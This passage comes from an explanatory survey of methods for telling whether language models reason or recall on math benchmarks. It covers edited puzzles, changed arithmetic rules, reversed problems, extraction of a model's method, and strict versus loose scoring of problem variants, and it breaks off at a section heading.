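A tester can avoid much of the objection that the edited problem is harder by making it easier than the original. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this with well-known riddles and logic puzzles, changing them to be as trivial as possible, and found that models usually kept using the reasoning from the original puzzles.

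*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes 80 such puzzles based on ten classic ones. Qwen3-32B got 67.7% of them right without a long chain of reasoning and 37.2% with one, though Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 66% either way. One puzzle changes the Fibonacci rabbit problem by making the pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. In one example, a reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial and treated the pair as only temporarily infertile, which brings back the Fibonacci sequence.

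Jang and colleagues also added unusual conditions to 34 AIME problems. With unrestricted reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the originals and 29.6% of the edited versions. When the team cut the model's reasoning short after about 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text), it solved 28.7% of the originals and 51.5% of the edited versions. If the edited problems were just harder, the model should have scored lower on them in both settings. The reversal is hard to explain unless something goes wrong during the longer reasoning, though the test used only 34 problems. In a similar test on 50 MATH problems, cutting the reasoning short also lowered the score on the originals and raised it on the edited versions, but the model still did better on the originals.

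To see whether the reasoning drifted towards the old solution, Jang and colleagues split each response into paragraphs and compared the embedding of every paragraph with those of the old and new solutions. Their contamination ratio is

(number of paragraphs closer to the old solution) / (total number of paragraphs).

Accuracy held up until the ratio reached about 40% and then fell sharply. In wrong responses, the ratio also rose as the reasoning went on. This measure uses the whole response, so it can detect a return to the old method even when the final answer is new. It is approximate because the old and new solutions share much of their wording, and a paragraph that fits both equally well must still be counted toward one.

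The effect also occurs in elementary problems. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary-school level, and changed a phrase or so in each to make the usual solution wrong. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 = 30/13 hours (misprinted in the paper as 30/12). In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% on the original problems to 29.9% on the edited ones, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

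A model might reasonably treat such an edit as a typo and answer a corrected version of the question. Yan and colleagues therefore added a note that the problems were correct and that the model should follow their literal wording. This raised o1's score to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%, so mistaking edits for typos explains some of the failures but far from all of them. Showing o1 the original problem and solution as well brought its score to 49.4%.

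The models did worst on the 32 problems with no solution. Without extra help, o1 got 13.8% of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%. Leaving these problems out raises the scores on the edited problems to only about 34% and 28%, so reluctance to call a problem unsolvable is not the main cause of the low scores.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning. But their scores count all wrong answers the same way, so they don't show how many errors repeated the old solution. People also fall for trick questions, so human scores on the same problems would make the results easier to interpret.

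### Changing what the symbols mean

A tester can change the rules of arithmetic instead of editing problems one at a time. The usual rules, which every model is in the habit of applying, then no longer hold. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) applies nine such changes to calculations from GSM8K solutions. In one, the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 = 1,230. In another, the digits of every number are reversed, so the solver reads 123 + 10 as 321 + 01, gets 322, and writes 223. A program sets the details of each change at random when it builds the test, so stored answers are of little use.

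Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions. For example, a rule that rotates the digits of each number by two places leaves 52 unchanged. These questions form the agreement set of a solver that ignores the new rules, so the baseline score is about 20%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 83.7% when the prompt described the rule and 96.4% when it also included 512 worked examples. With eight examples and no description, it scored 73.3%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.1% with eight examples and 34.7% with 64. Its math-trained version scored 25.3% with eight examples and 20.4% with 64. A model that did ordinary arithmetic throughout would also score 20.4%.

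O'Brien and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers into reversions, which would be right in ordinary arithmetic, and novel errors, which were wrong under both sets of rules. With more examples, reversions became rarer and novel errors more common, so the model had begun to attempt the new rules but was getting them wrong. When the changes swapped or reversed digits, reversions remained frequent even after 512 examples.

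The test provides little evidence about how a model solved any particular problem. A model that reverts to ordinary arithmetic has a valid method for ordinary arithmetic but mistakenly uses it where the prompt has ruled it out.

### Scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on MATH-Perturb's hard edits, the puzzles of Jang and colleagues, *Recitation over Reasoning* or MatheMagic. GPT-5 is the newest model with a published result on any of them. The notes to MATH-Perturb's leaderboard mention no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

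The closest recent evidence is from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which distorted the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. Commercial models generally handled the distortions well, but the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52% on average. The distortions change how a problem looks but not which technique solves it, so the results don't show whether current models still apply familiar techniques out of place. The failure rates from 2024 and 2025 are too old to show this either.

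## Finding errors that new numbers do not reveal

Some mistakes never affect the answer, whatever numbers the problem uses, so testers need other methods to find them. The solver who mixes up both the riders and the cities in the cyclists' problem makes two such mistakes.

### Why every instance comes out right

One equation can illustrate three such faults. If r and s are the solutions of x² − px + q = 0, then r + s = p and rs = q. With p = 7 and q = 10, the solutions are 2 and 5.

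- The question hides the error. Suppose it asks for r² + s², which equals (r + s)² − 2rs = 49 − 20 = 29. A solver who thinks that the sum of the solutions is −7 also gets 29, because squaring removes the sign.
- The errors cancel identically. Suppose the question asks for 1/r + 1/s, which equals (r + s)/(rs) = 7/10. A solver who gets the signs of both the sum and the product wrong divides −7 by −10 and still gets 7/10.
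- The justification is missing. Suppose the question asks for r + s. A solver answers 7 because the sum matched p in three other equations, and has no proof that it always does.

With letters in place of numbers, the first solver computes (−p)² − 2q, which is p² − 2q. The second computes (−p)/(−q), which is p/q, and the third computes p. All three formulas are correct for every p and q that the problem allows, so each solver's agreement set contains every instance, and changing the numbers cannot reveal the errors.

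Yeadon and colleagues found a real case of identical cancellation in a solution to a hard physics question. The answer was a product of two parts, and the model had put the same unwanted factor into both. This factor was the Jacobi symbol (2/n), a function from number theory that equals 1 or −1 when n is odd. The two copies multiplied to 1, so the final formula was right for every n.

### Asking for a different quantity

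Changing the question can reveal the first two solvers' errors. If the tester asks for the sum of the solutions, the first answers −7 instead of 7. If the tester asks for r² + s², the second computes 49 + 20 and answers 69 instead of 29.

When a question hides an error, the tester should ask for the quantity as it was before the step that lost information, such as the signed value instead of the absolute value, or the fraction instead of the sum of its numerator and denominator. When two errors cancel, the new question should depend on only one of them. The constants can still matter. In the physics problem, asking for one of the two parts would expose the extra factor when n is 3 or 5, where (2/n) is −1, but not when n is 7, where it is 1.

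No question of this sort exposes the third solver, whose rule for the sum is true and gives true results wherever it applies.

### Working backwards from the answer

A tester can also give the solver the answer and ask for one of the inputs. For example, if p is positive and the squares of the solutions of x² − px + 10 = 0 add up to 29, what is p?

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) used such backward questions to choose between a language model's candidate answers. It hid a number in the problem, supplied each candidate in turn, and counted how often the model recovered the hidden number. *MetaMath* (2023) used backward questions as training data, because earlier models did much worse on them than on ordinary questions. In its example, a model correctly works out that James pays $110 for five 4-pound packs of beef. When the question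 gives the $110 and hides the number of packs, the model answers 27 instead of five. *Fill in the Blank* (2023) describes the task as a form of abduction, or reasoning from a result back to its cause, with only one right answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, published in May 2026, automated the construction of these questions:

1. A program picks a number in the original problem at random and hides it.
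2. It adds the original answer as a known fact and asks for the hidden number.
3. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural problem.
4. In a separate step, Gemini 3 Flash tries to solve the new problem. It rejects the problem if the text gives the answer away or allows more than one answer.
5. A program accepts the problem only if this solution equals the hidden number. Otherwise the process starts again.

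The correct answer is known from the start, so nobody has to derive an answer function. Step 4 is necessary because a hidden number can sometimes be inferred from the rest of the problem. For example, one problem asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of the three people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. Hiding the "three" doesn't help, because a solver can count the names. The process still produced usable versions of 96 of 100 GSM8K problems, all 100 problems from MATH-500, and 28 of 30 from each year's AIME.

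Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, none of them among the leading models of 2026, and collected ten responses to each problem. The table shows the average accuracy of five models on the original and reversed problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6% → 96.5% | 69.0% → 74.2% | 56.8% → 37.5% | 41.8% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% → 84.7% | 62.2% → 64.5% | 40.0% → 31.8% | 32.1% → 22.9% |
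| Gemma3-27B | 95.0% → 96.1% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 25.0% → 26.8% | 16.4% → 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4% → 95.6% | 65.1% → 67.9% | 12.1% → 18.2% | 4.6% → 36.8% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5% → 81.8% | 50.4% → 54.1% | 8.2% → 4.3% | 1.1% → 23.2% |

The effect of reversal varied. On AIME 2025, 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed problems, some by more than 20 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems partly explain these gains. Reversal probably also made some problems easier, since a solver can try small numbers until one produces the given answer.

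The averages also hide many changes on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues counted a problem as solved if most of the ten responses were right. On MATH-500, the models solved an average of 51.7% of the originals and 53.9% of the reversed versions. But 13.5% of the problems went from solved to unsolved, about a quarter of those the models had originally solved. Slightly more went from unsolved to solved. Reversing a problem can also reveal errors that changing its numbers does not, since some models failed on reversed GSM8K problems that they had solved with new names and numbers.

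### What a failure in reverse shows

Failing the reversed problem is weak evidence against the original solution, because the reversed problem can require different mathematics. To find r³ + s³ for the equation above, a solver puts p = 7 and q = 10 into p³ − 3pq and gets 133. To find p from 133 and q = 10, the solver needs to solve the cubic equation p³ − 30p = 133. Many students could do the first but not the second, and their first solution would still be valid.

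Zhao and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from recall by measuring how hard each reversed problem was, using the share of models that failed it. An average of about 80% of models failed the AIME problems that went from solved to unsolved, which suggests that many of these had become harder. On the English grade-school problems, the average was 44%. They argue that many failures on grade-school problems happened because models reverted to the original answer, but their figures give this little support. Across 11 languages, at most 3.7% of the failures on problems that had been solved in their original form repeated the original answer.

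Even these few cases are ambiguous, because a reversed problem includes the original answer as a given. In one example, a model correctly calculated −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The original answer was 20, which could have come from the model's training data or from the question. Overall, 1.4% of answers to reversed GSM8K problems matched the original answer, compared with 1.8% after ordinary renumbering.

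Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. For pairs of models, Zhao and colleagues took the MATH-500 problems that at least one model had solved only in the original form, and calculated the share that both had solved only in that form. This share averaged 38% within families and 18% between them. Shared training data could explain the difference, but so could shared habits such as writing long solutions. The team cut off responses after 4,096 tokens (8,192 for AIME), which is short for a reasoning model, so a model could run out of space on a reversed problem that needed a longer solution. The limit may also be why Qwen3-32B scored lower on the original MATH-500 problems than the much smaller Gemma3-4B.

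A correct answer to a backward question does not rule out errors that cancel for every input either. The solver who thinks that the sum of the solutions is −p sets (−p)² − 20 equal to 29, finds that p is 7 or −7, and correctly chooses 7. If a faulty method gives the same output as the valid one for every input, working backward from any output also leads to the same inputs. A backward question therefore exposes this solver only if it requires a different calculation. It is better at exposing a solver who recalls the final answer, because knowing that answer doesn't help the solver find the missing input.

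### Choosing constants that break a skipped condition

Other faults produce wrong answers only for constants that a tester would not normally choose. A solver who reduces ax = 3a to x = 3 has divided by a without checking that it isn't zero. The answer is right unless a is 0, in which case every number is a solution. A template that draws a from 1 to 50 can never reveal the omission, and one that draws from 0 to 50 rarely will, so the tester has to include 0 on purpose.

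A problem from MATH has a less obvious condition. A point (x, y) is chosen at random from a rectangle 3 units long and 2 units high, with one corner at (0, 0). What is the probability that x is less than y? The points with x < y form a triangle with an area of 2, and the rectangle has an area of 6, so the answer is 1/3.

Suppose a solver instead replaces y with its average value, 1, and says that x is less than 1 with probability 1/3. For a rectangle of length l and height h, this method gives h/(2l). The method is correct whenever the rectangle is at least as long as it is high, though it sounds like a mistake. For any fixed y up to l, the probability that x is less than y is y/l, so the average probability depends only on the average of y.

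The method fails when the rectangle is higher than it is long, because once y exceeds l the chance is 1, not y/l. In a rectangle 2 units long and 3 high, the solver's method gives 3/4, but the correct answer is 2/3. A tester who changes the numbers but keeps the rectangle longer than it is high would never see this error. Template writers usually try to preserve the original's unstated conditions, as they should when testing for recall. They need a second set of instances that deliberately break those conditions to find any that the solver failed to check.

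### Running the written method on new numbers

In all of these tests, the model solves a new question from scratch, so a correct answer is weak evidence of whether its solution to the original question was valid. To test that solution, the tester has to extract the method from it and run the same method on new constants.

Suppose a model explains its answer to the rectangle problem like this: the rectangle consists of three vertical strips, each 1 unit wide, and x is less than y only in the first strip, so the probability is 1/3. This is wrong, since the point (1.5, 1.8) is in the second strip. The tester can check the method without spotting that:

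1. Write the method as a formula. The number of strips is the length, so the formula is 1/l.
2. Run it on the original constants. It gives 1/3, which matches the model's answer.
3. Run it on new constants. For a rectangle 5 units long and 4 high, it gives 1/5.
4. Compare the result with the answer function, which is h/(2l) if h is at most l, and 1 − l/(2h) otherwise. The correct value is 2/5.

If the tester had only posed the 5-by-4 problem to the model, it might have drawn the correct triangle this time and answered 2/5.

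The table compares this method with the averaging method and with a third, which always uses a triangle with an area of 2.

| Length and height | Correct answer | Strips: 1/l | Average of y: h/(2l) | Fixed triangle: 2/(lh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 (original) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 and 4 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/10 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

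Writing the method as a formula takes judgment. If a solution mentions "a triangle with two sides of length 2", each 2 could be the height or a fixed number, and the choice changes the formula. Whoever extracts the formula also has to avoid correcting any mistakes in the method.

When errors cancel for every input, the final formula is correct, so the tester has to check the intermediate steps too. The solver with the wrong sign writes the sum of the solutions as −p. Comparing this with the correct value, p, reveals the mistake unless p = 0.

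### Turning a solution into a program

The fixed triangle comes from a program in *Executable Functional Abstractions* by Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn a problem and its worked solution into a program that draws new constants, writes the new question and computes its answer. They wanted to produce new problems, but a tester could use the same approach to check a solution.

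Each program had to pass five automatic tests. It had to contain the required functions, run without errors, produce instances that differ, always give the same answer for the same constants, and reproduce the original problem and answer. Only the last test compares an answer with a known correct one, and it does so only for the original constants.

The rectangle program passed all five. It always computes the triangle's area as 0.5 × 2 × 2, which is right only for the original rectangle's dimensions. It also generates only rectangles that are at least as high as they are long, so nearly all of its new answers are wrong. For a rectangle 1 unit long and 1.5 high, it gives a probability of 4/3. Another program that passed, for a problem about remainders, sets x to 52 whatever the equations are. After five rounds of training, 79% of programs for the hardest MATH problems passed, but these examples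 show that the share of correct programs must be lower. Comparing each program with an independent answer function at a few new points would have caught both faults.

A tester might instead ask the model for a general formula. Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, tried this with a version of GPT-3 on 150 simple word problems. They posed each problem once with numbers and once with letters, and treated two formulas as equal if they agreed on 20 random sets of values. The model got 68.9% of the numerical answers and 64.2% of the formulas right. But its formula gave the same value as its numerical answer only 51.2% of the time, so a formula the model produces separately is weak evidence of how it got the number.

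Gaur and Saunshi showed the model its numerical solution before asking for the formula, which raised the match between the two to 63.1%. When the formula and the numerical answer still disagreed, they explicitly asked the model to copy its numerical answer, which raised the match to 74%. This makes the formula fit the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the formula to get that answer.

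In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) used newer models and had each one apply its own formula. In their example, Janet collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which gives the formula (a − b − c)d. The model then has to apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

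On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems directly and 86.9% with its own formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% and 72.0%. Some of these failures were only arithmetic errors. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems and applied it correctly to 181 of them. With much larger numbers, it applied the formula correctly to only 90 of the 191. A tester who wants to judge the formula should therefore have a computer evaluate it.

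*UTMath* (2024) requires a general method from the start, since the model must write code that solves a whole class of problems. The code must pass all of a problem's test cases, which average more than 68 per problem. This tests whether the model can find a general method, but not whether it used one to answer a particular problem.

### Fresh code for every variant

Code makes a model's method explicit, but the method can still be wrong. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, from May 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered grade-school problems. In one code-based approach the model wrote a single program, and in the other it wrote and ran code one step at a time.

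| Method | Original | Altered | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

The differences between the methods could be chance (p = 0.096). One ambiguous question may also account for much of code's apparent disadvantage. Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the total he now has. Both code-based methods failed on 9 of the question's 11 altered versions, while written reasoning failed on 2. Without this question, step-by-step code and written reasoning would have had about the same number of new failures.

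When the model sets up a problem wrongly, the computer carries out the wrong calculation without error. Running the code step by step doesn't reveal the mistake, because each step produces a plausible number and no error message. In this study, the model wrote new code for every variant, so the results don't show whether its first program would have worked on the new numbers. A tester could easily have checked this for the single programs by replacing the value of each variable and running the old program again, because the prompts encouraged clear variable names.

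### Errors that only a reader can find

In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues published the most useful evidence on how often a correct answer depends on a faulty argument. They sorted the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step by the role the false step played. The last column of the table, an assessment of what variants could find, is not from their study.

| Part played by the false step | Solutions | Example | Could a variant expose it? |
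|---|---|---|---|
| The model was exploring, or later corrected the step | 8 | Gives the rank of a matrix as 1, later works out that it is d, and uses d | No, since the answer doesn't use the false value |
| It was a side remark | 7 | Misdescribes a wave whose amplitude the question asks for | Only if the new question asks about the remark |
| It was a numerical or algebraic error that the conclusion could absorb | 7 | Puts the same factor of 1 or −1 into both parts of a product | Sometimes, with a changed question or well-chosen constants |
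| The argument for the answer failed | 2 | Assumes that certain values come in equal pairs | Yes, with the right constants |

In one of the last two cases, the question asked how many of a system's eigenvalues are below 14. The model counted a zero and a pair of equal values, and correctly answered three. The values in the pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but the answer was still correct because both are below 14. With a limit of 11.82, the correct answer would have been two, which the model could not have reached by assuming the values were equal. A tester would need to know the values to choose that limit, since a limit picked at random would rarely fall between them.

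The other case, about a violin, has no numbers to change. The question was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down", which is correct because the mute adds mass, but its reasoning was that the amplitude goes down. To expose the error, a tester would need a situation in which the frequency and amplitude move in opposite directions.

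For the 15 solutions in the first two rows, extracting the formula would not reveal the error either, because the false statement isn't part of the calculation. These errors don't undermine the answer, but they matter if the solution is used for teaching, because a student could pick up a false belief. Yeadon and colleagues also didn't count a missing proof as an error unless the unproved statement was false, so the 24 do not include cases where the solver has a true rule but no good reason for it. Someone has to read the argument to find those cases.

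A reader can also notice when the written steps do not lead to the answer. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and told it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were correct in only 24 of them.

But reading is not fully reliable. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists check most of the solutions and, separately, two AI models debate them. The two groups agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both found an error, they identified the same step as the first error only 51.4% of the time. Eight other AI models, working alone, found about half of the 24 errors on average.

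Giving these eight models the correct answer raised their detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but did not improve it on the 24. Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the models solutions with a wrong final answer and told them that answer was correct. The models then reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. It is therefore safer to have a model check the steps before it sees the answer key.

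## Scoring several variants of one problem

A tester who gives a model five versions of a problem has to combine its answers into one score. The same answers can look like a small decline or a collapse, depending on the rule for combining them.

### Loose and strict scores

Yao and colleagues score VAR-MATH, their set of templates from the AMC and AIME contests, in both of the usual ways. Suppose a problem has K variants. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_K be 1 for each variant that the model answers correctly and 0 for each that it gets wrong. Then

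loose score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K)/K

strict score = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_K

and the score for the whole benchmark is the average over all problems. A model that gets four of five variants right has a loose score of 0.8 on that problem and a strict score of 0.

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore asked the smaller models each question 16 times. They drew one of the 16 responses to each variant at random, computed both scores, and averaged the results over many draws. With enough draws, the loose score for a problem approaches the average of the model's success rates on the variants, and the strict score approaches their product. If a model gets three of the five variants right every time, the fourth in 12 of 16 attempts and the fifth in 8 of 16, its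 loose score is 0.85 and its strict score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score, because a model that understands a problem should solve every variant of it. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict score for the same reason on 5,062 undergraduate problems, each in three versions. OpenAI's o1-mini did best, getting about 68% of all answers right and solving all three versions of 56.3% of the problems.

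A solver with a valid method can still make mistakes, but the reasoning behind the strict score assumes otherwise. Xu and colleagues found that calculation errors were a major cause of o1-mini's failures. Students make mistakes too. On a sample of 100 of the problems, which come from a university's homework system, students were right 56.5% of the time on their first attempt and 96.1% on their last.

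### The reasoning gap

Functional MATH, the collection of MATH problems rewritten as programs, has an even stricter rule. A problem counts towards a model's functional accuracy only if the model solves the original and all three new instances. Srivastava and colleagues define the reasoning gap as

(original accuracy − functional accuracy)/original accuracy.

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems and passed 541 under the stricter rule, so its gap was 758/1,299, or 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%. The models date from early 2024 or before. The prompts were simple, with a few worked examples, and Srivastava and colleagues expect better prompting to shrink the gaps. But leaving out the 239 passes on problems that nobody could vary raises GPT-4's gap to about 72%.

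The gap can never be negative, even for a model that does better with new numbers than with the old ones, because every problem that counts towards functional accuracy also counts towards original accuracy. Random slips alone can create a large gap. A solver that gets any version of any problem right 75% of the time has an expected gap of 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

Srivastava and colleagues report that the gap was already close to its final size with one new version of each problem, grew slightly with a second and hardly changed with a third. They conclude that a model can reason about the problems it solves every time, since it would rarely solve four versions by accident. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model failed on the others. A hypothetical model might always solve a tenth of the problems and solve each of the rest 18% of the time, whatever the numbers. Its accuracy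 on the original problems would be 26%, the same as GPT-4's. Its gap would be 51% after one new version, 60% after two and 61% after three, even though changing the numbers doesn't make any problem harder for it.

Gaps from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the definitions vary. Xu and colleagues also use the term "reasoning gap", but they subtract the strict score from the average over all versions, which gives about 12 points for o1-mini. That difference is 17% of the average. They also report it as 21% of the strict score.

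### VAR-MATH under both rules

Yao and colleagues report original, loose and strict scores side by side, so readers can separate the effect of new numbers from that of the scoring rule. The table gives the three scores, in that order, for six of their thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 / 22.7 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 7.9 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 3.2 / 0.0 |
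| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 / 54.4 / 36.8 | 34.0 / 22.3 / 12.8 | 9.2 / 8.4 / 1.2 |
| Light-R1-7B | 78.6 / 75.8 / 54.9 | 40.8 / 40.6 / 23.8 | 32.7 / 30.3 / 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 / 85.7 / 69.8 | 51.7 / 50.9 / 29.8 | 37.3 / 32.2 / 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.8 / 82.3 / 73.7 | 81.5 / 75.2 / 61.3 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 100.0 / 98.2 / 93.4 | 91.8 / 89.0 / 78.1 | 93.4 / 87.0 / 76.7 |

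On AIME 2024, Light-R1-7B did about as well on the variants as on the originals, with a loose score of 40.6 compared with 40.8. Its score falls to 23.8 when it has to get every variant of a problem right. Yao and colleagues cite this 17-point drop from the original score as a sign of overfitting to particular numbers and of inconsistent reasoning, but 16.8 of those points come from the requirement to get every variant right.

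The figures in the paper's abstract have the same problem. It reports that the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are strict scores for the 7B models, and the averages include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model the paper contrasts with the trained ones. For the five trained models alone, the strict drops are 39%, 57% and 67%, while the loose drops are 10%, 14% and 10%. The strict drops grow because the contests get harder. A solver that gets each variant right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting five right, but if it gets each right 50% of the time, the chance is 3%.

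Some models did get worse with new numbers. Oat-Zero-7B, a trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fell from 34.0 to 22.3 on AIME 2024 even under the loose rule, but only from 9.2 to 8.4 on AIME 2025. Recall would explain both results, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that the base model's training data included questions from the 2024 contest but not from 2025. But each contest has only 30 problems, and the 2025 score started too low to fall as far.

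Mistakes in the templates also lower scores more under the strict rule. If 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect solver would have a loose score of 98% and an expected strict score of about 90% on problems with five variants. The lottery template with the misleading list of numbers could alone lower a careful model's score on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points, since it is one of 30 problems.

### How much slips lower the strict score

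A tester might estimate how much of a drop slips can explain by raising the loose score to the power K. On AIME 2025, o4-mini had a loose score of 87.0%. With K = 5, this calculation gives about 50%, far below the model's actual strict score of 76.7%.

The estimate is too low because a model is more reliable on some problems than on others. If a model solves each variant of problem i with probability p_i, and its slips are independent, it solves all K variants with probability p_i^K. For N problems, the expected strict score is therefore

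(p₁^K + p₂^K + … + p_N^K)/N,

the average of the powers, not the power of the average. The two are equal only if the model is equally reliable on every problem. Otherwise the average of the powers is higher. For example, a model that always solves three-quarters of the problems and gets each variant of the rest right 48% of the time also has a loose score of 87%. Its expected strict score is 75.6%, close to what o4-mini achieved.

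The estimate also needs a smaller correction because five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems have no template. Yao and colleagues seem to have included each of these problems once, so the model had to solve each only once. Allowing for this raises the estimate for an equally reliable model from 50% to 56%.

The strict score also depends on how failures are spread within a problem. Suppose a solver fails at random on a fifth of its attempts at each of five variants. Its loose score is 0.8 and its expected strict score is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A solver with a wrong rule that always works on four variants and never on the fifth also has a loose score of 0.8, but its strict score is 0. A tester can tell these solvers apart by giving them each variant several times.

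*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests models on ten variants of each of 501 questions containing images. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the variants right, and it got all ten variants right for 34.7% of the questions. For 21.8% of the questions, it solved some variants but failed others every time it tried them.

One question shows a graph of |x − a|, which has a sharp corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o was right every time when the corner was at 0. On one variant with the corner elsewhere, it gave the same wrong answer in 90% of attempts, and it also failed seven of the eight other shifted versions that Zou and colleagues tried. It kept placing the corner at 0. That looks like a rule with a small agreement set, though the model may have misread the graph. Zou and colleagues sorted the errors of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that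 a third were mistakes in reading the figure.

### Asking the original just as often

A strict score on K variants needs a comparison that gives the model the same number of chances to make a mistake. The simplest is to ask the original question K times and count it as solved only if all K answers are right. If Light-R1-7B also scored about 24% on this test, changing the numbers in the problem would have had no effect on its score.

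Yao and colleagues do not report this control, but they could compute it from the 16 responses they collected to each original question. If 12 of the 16 are correct, the chance that five different responses chosen at random are all correct is (12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8)/(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12), or 18%. Their usual procedure, drawing with replacement, would give 0.75⁵, or 24%, which is too high on average because it can draw the same correct response more than once. The variants don't have this problem, since each draw comes from a separate set of responses.

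The control requires some randomness in the answers. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which determines this randomness, to zero, as Xu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues did, so that the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. The model can still make a mistake on one set of numbers and not on another, but it will nearly always repeat its result on the original. High agreement between repeated answers, such as the 92% to 99% that Zou and colleagues report, is partly a result of this setting. To use the control, a tester should ask the originals and the variants at the same nonzero temperature.

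When a study compares average accuracy instead of requiring a model to pass several variants, repeating the test can show whether a drop in accuracy was due to chance. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 87 advanced problems and altered versions of them in three separate runs. The model solved 38, 38 and 35 of the originals and 15, 19 and 18 of the altered versions. Individual answers changed between runs, but accuracy fell by 20 to 26 percentage points every time, so slips did not cause the drop. The altered problems might still be harder.

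### Studies that start from correct answers

Some studies keep only the problems a model has already answered correctly and then count how many it fails in a new form. Barker and colleagues did this, measuring drops from a baseline of 100%. Accuracy can only fall from there, and it will usually fall even if the problems stay the same, because some of the first answers were lucky.

If a model solves problem i with probability p_i and is retested on only the problems it got right, its expected accuracy is the average of p_i² divided by the average of p_i, with both averages taken over all the original problems. Suppose it always solves half the problems and solves each of the others 50% of the time. It gets 75% right at first. On the problems it got right, it scores 83% the second time, so it appears to lose 17 points on identical questions. If it must instead solve three more equally hard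 versions of each problem it got right, it passes on 71% of those problems, a reasoning gap of 29%.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of selection with many attempts. For each problem a model had solved, another model wrote up to 15 new wordings with the same meaning and answer, using feedback from earlier attempts to make the next one harder. The first model failed a problem if it got any of the wordings wrong. On GSM8K, the failure rate ranged from 47.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 94.0% for Llama-3.2-1B.

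Repeated attempts alone could produce some of these failures. A model that gets any wording right 95% of the time would fail at least one of 15 independent attempts 54% of the time. Only failures beyond those expected from repetition are evidence that the wording matters. Hou and colleagues attribute the failures to the rewrites and ran a controlled experiment to rule out repeated sampling as the cause.

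If a study keeps only the problems a model first answered correctly, the fair control is to give the model each original problem again, as many times as it is given new versions of that problem, and to judge failure by the same rule.

### How much several passes prove

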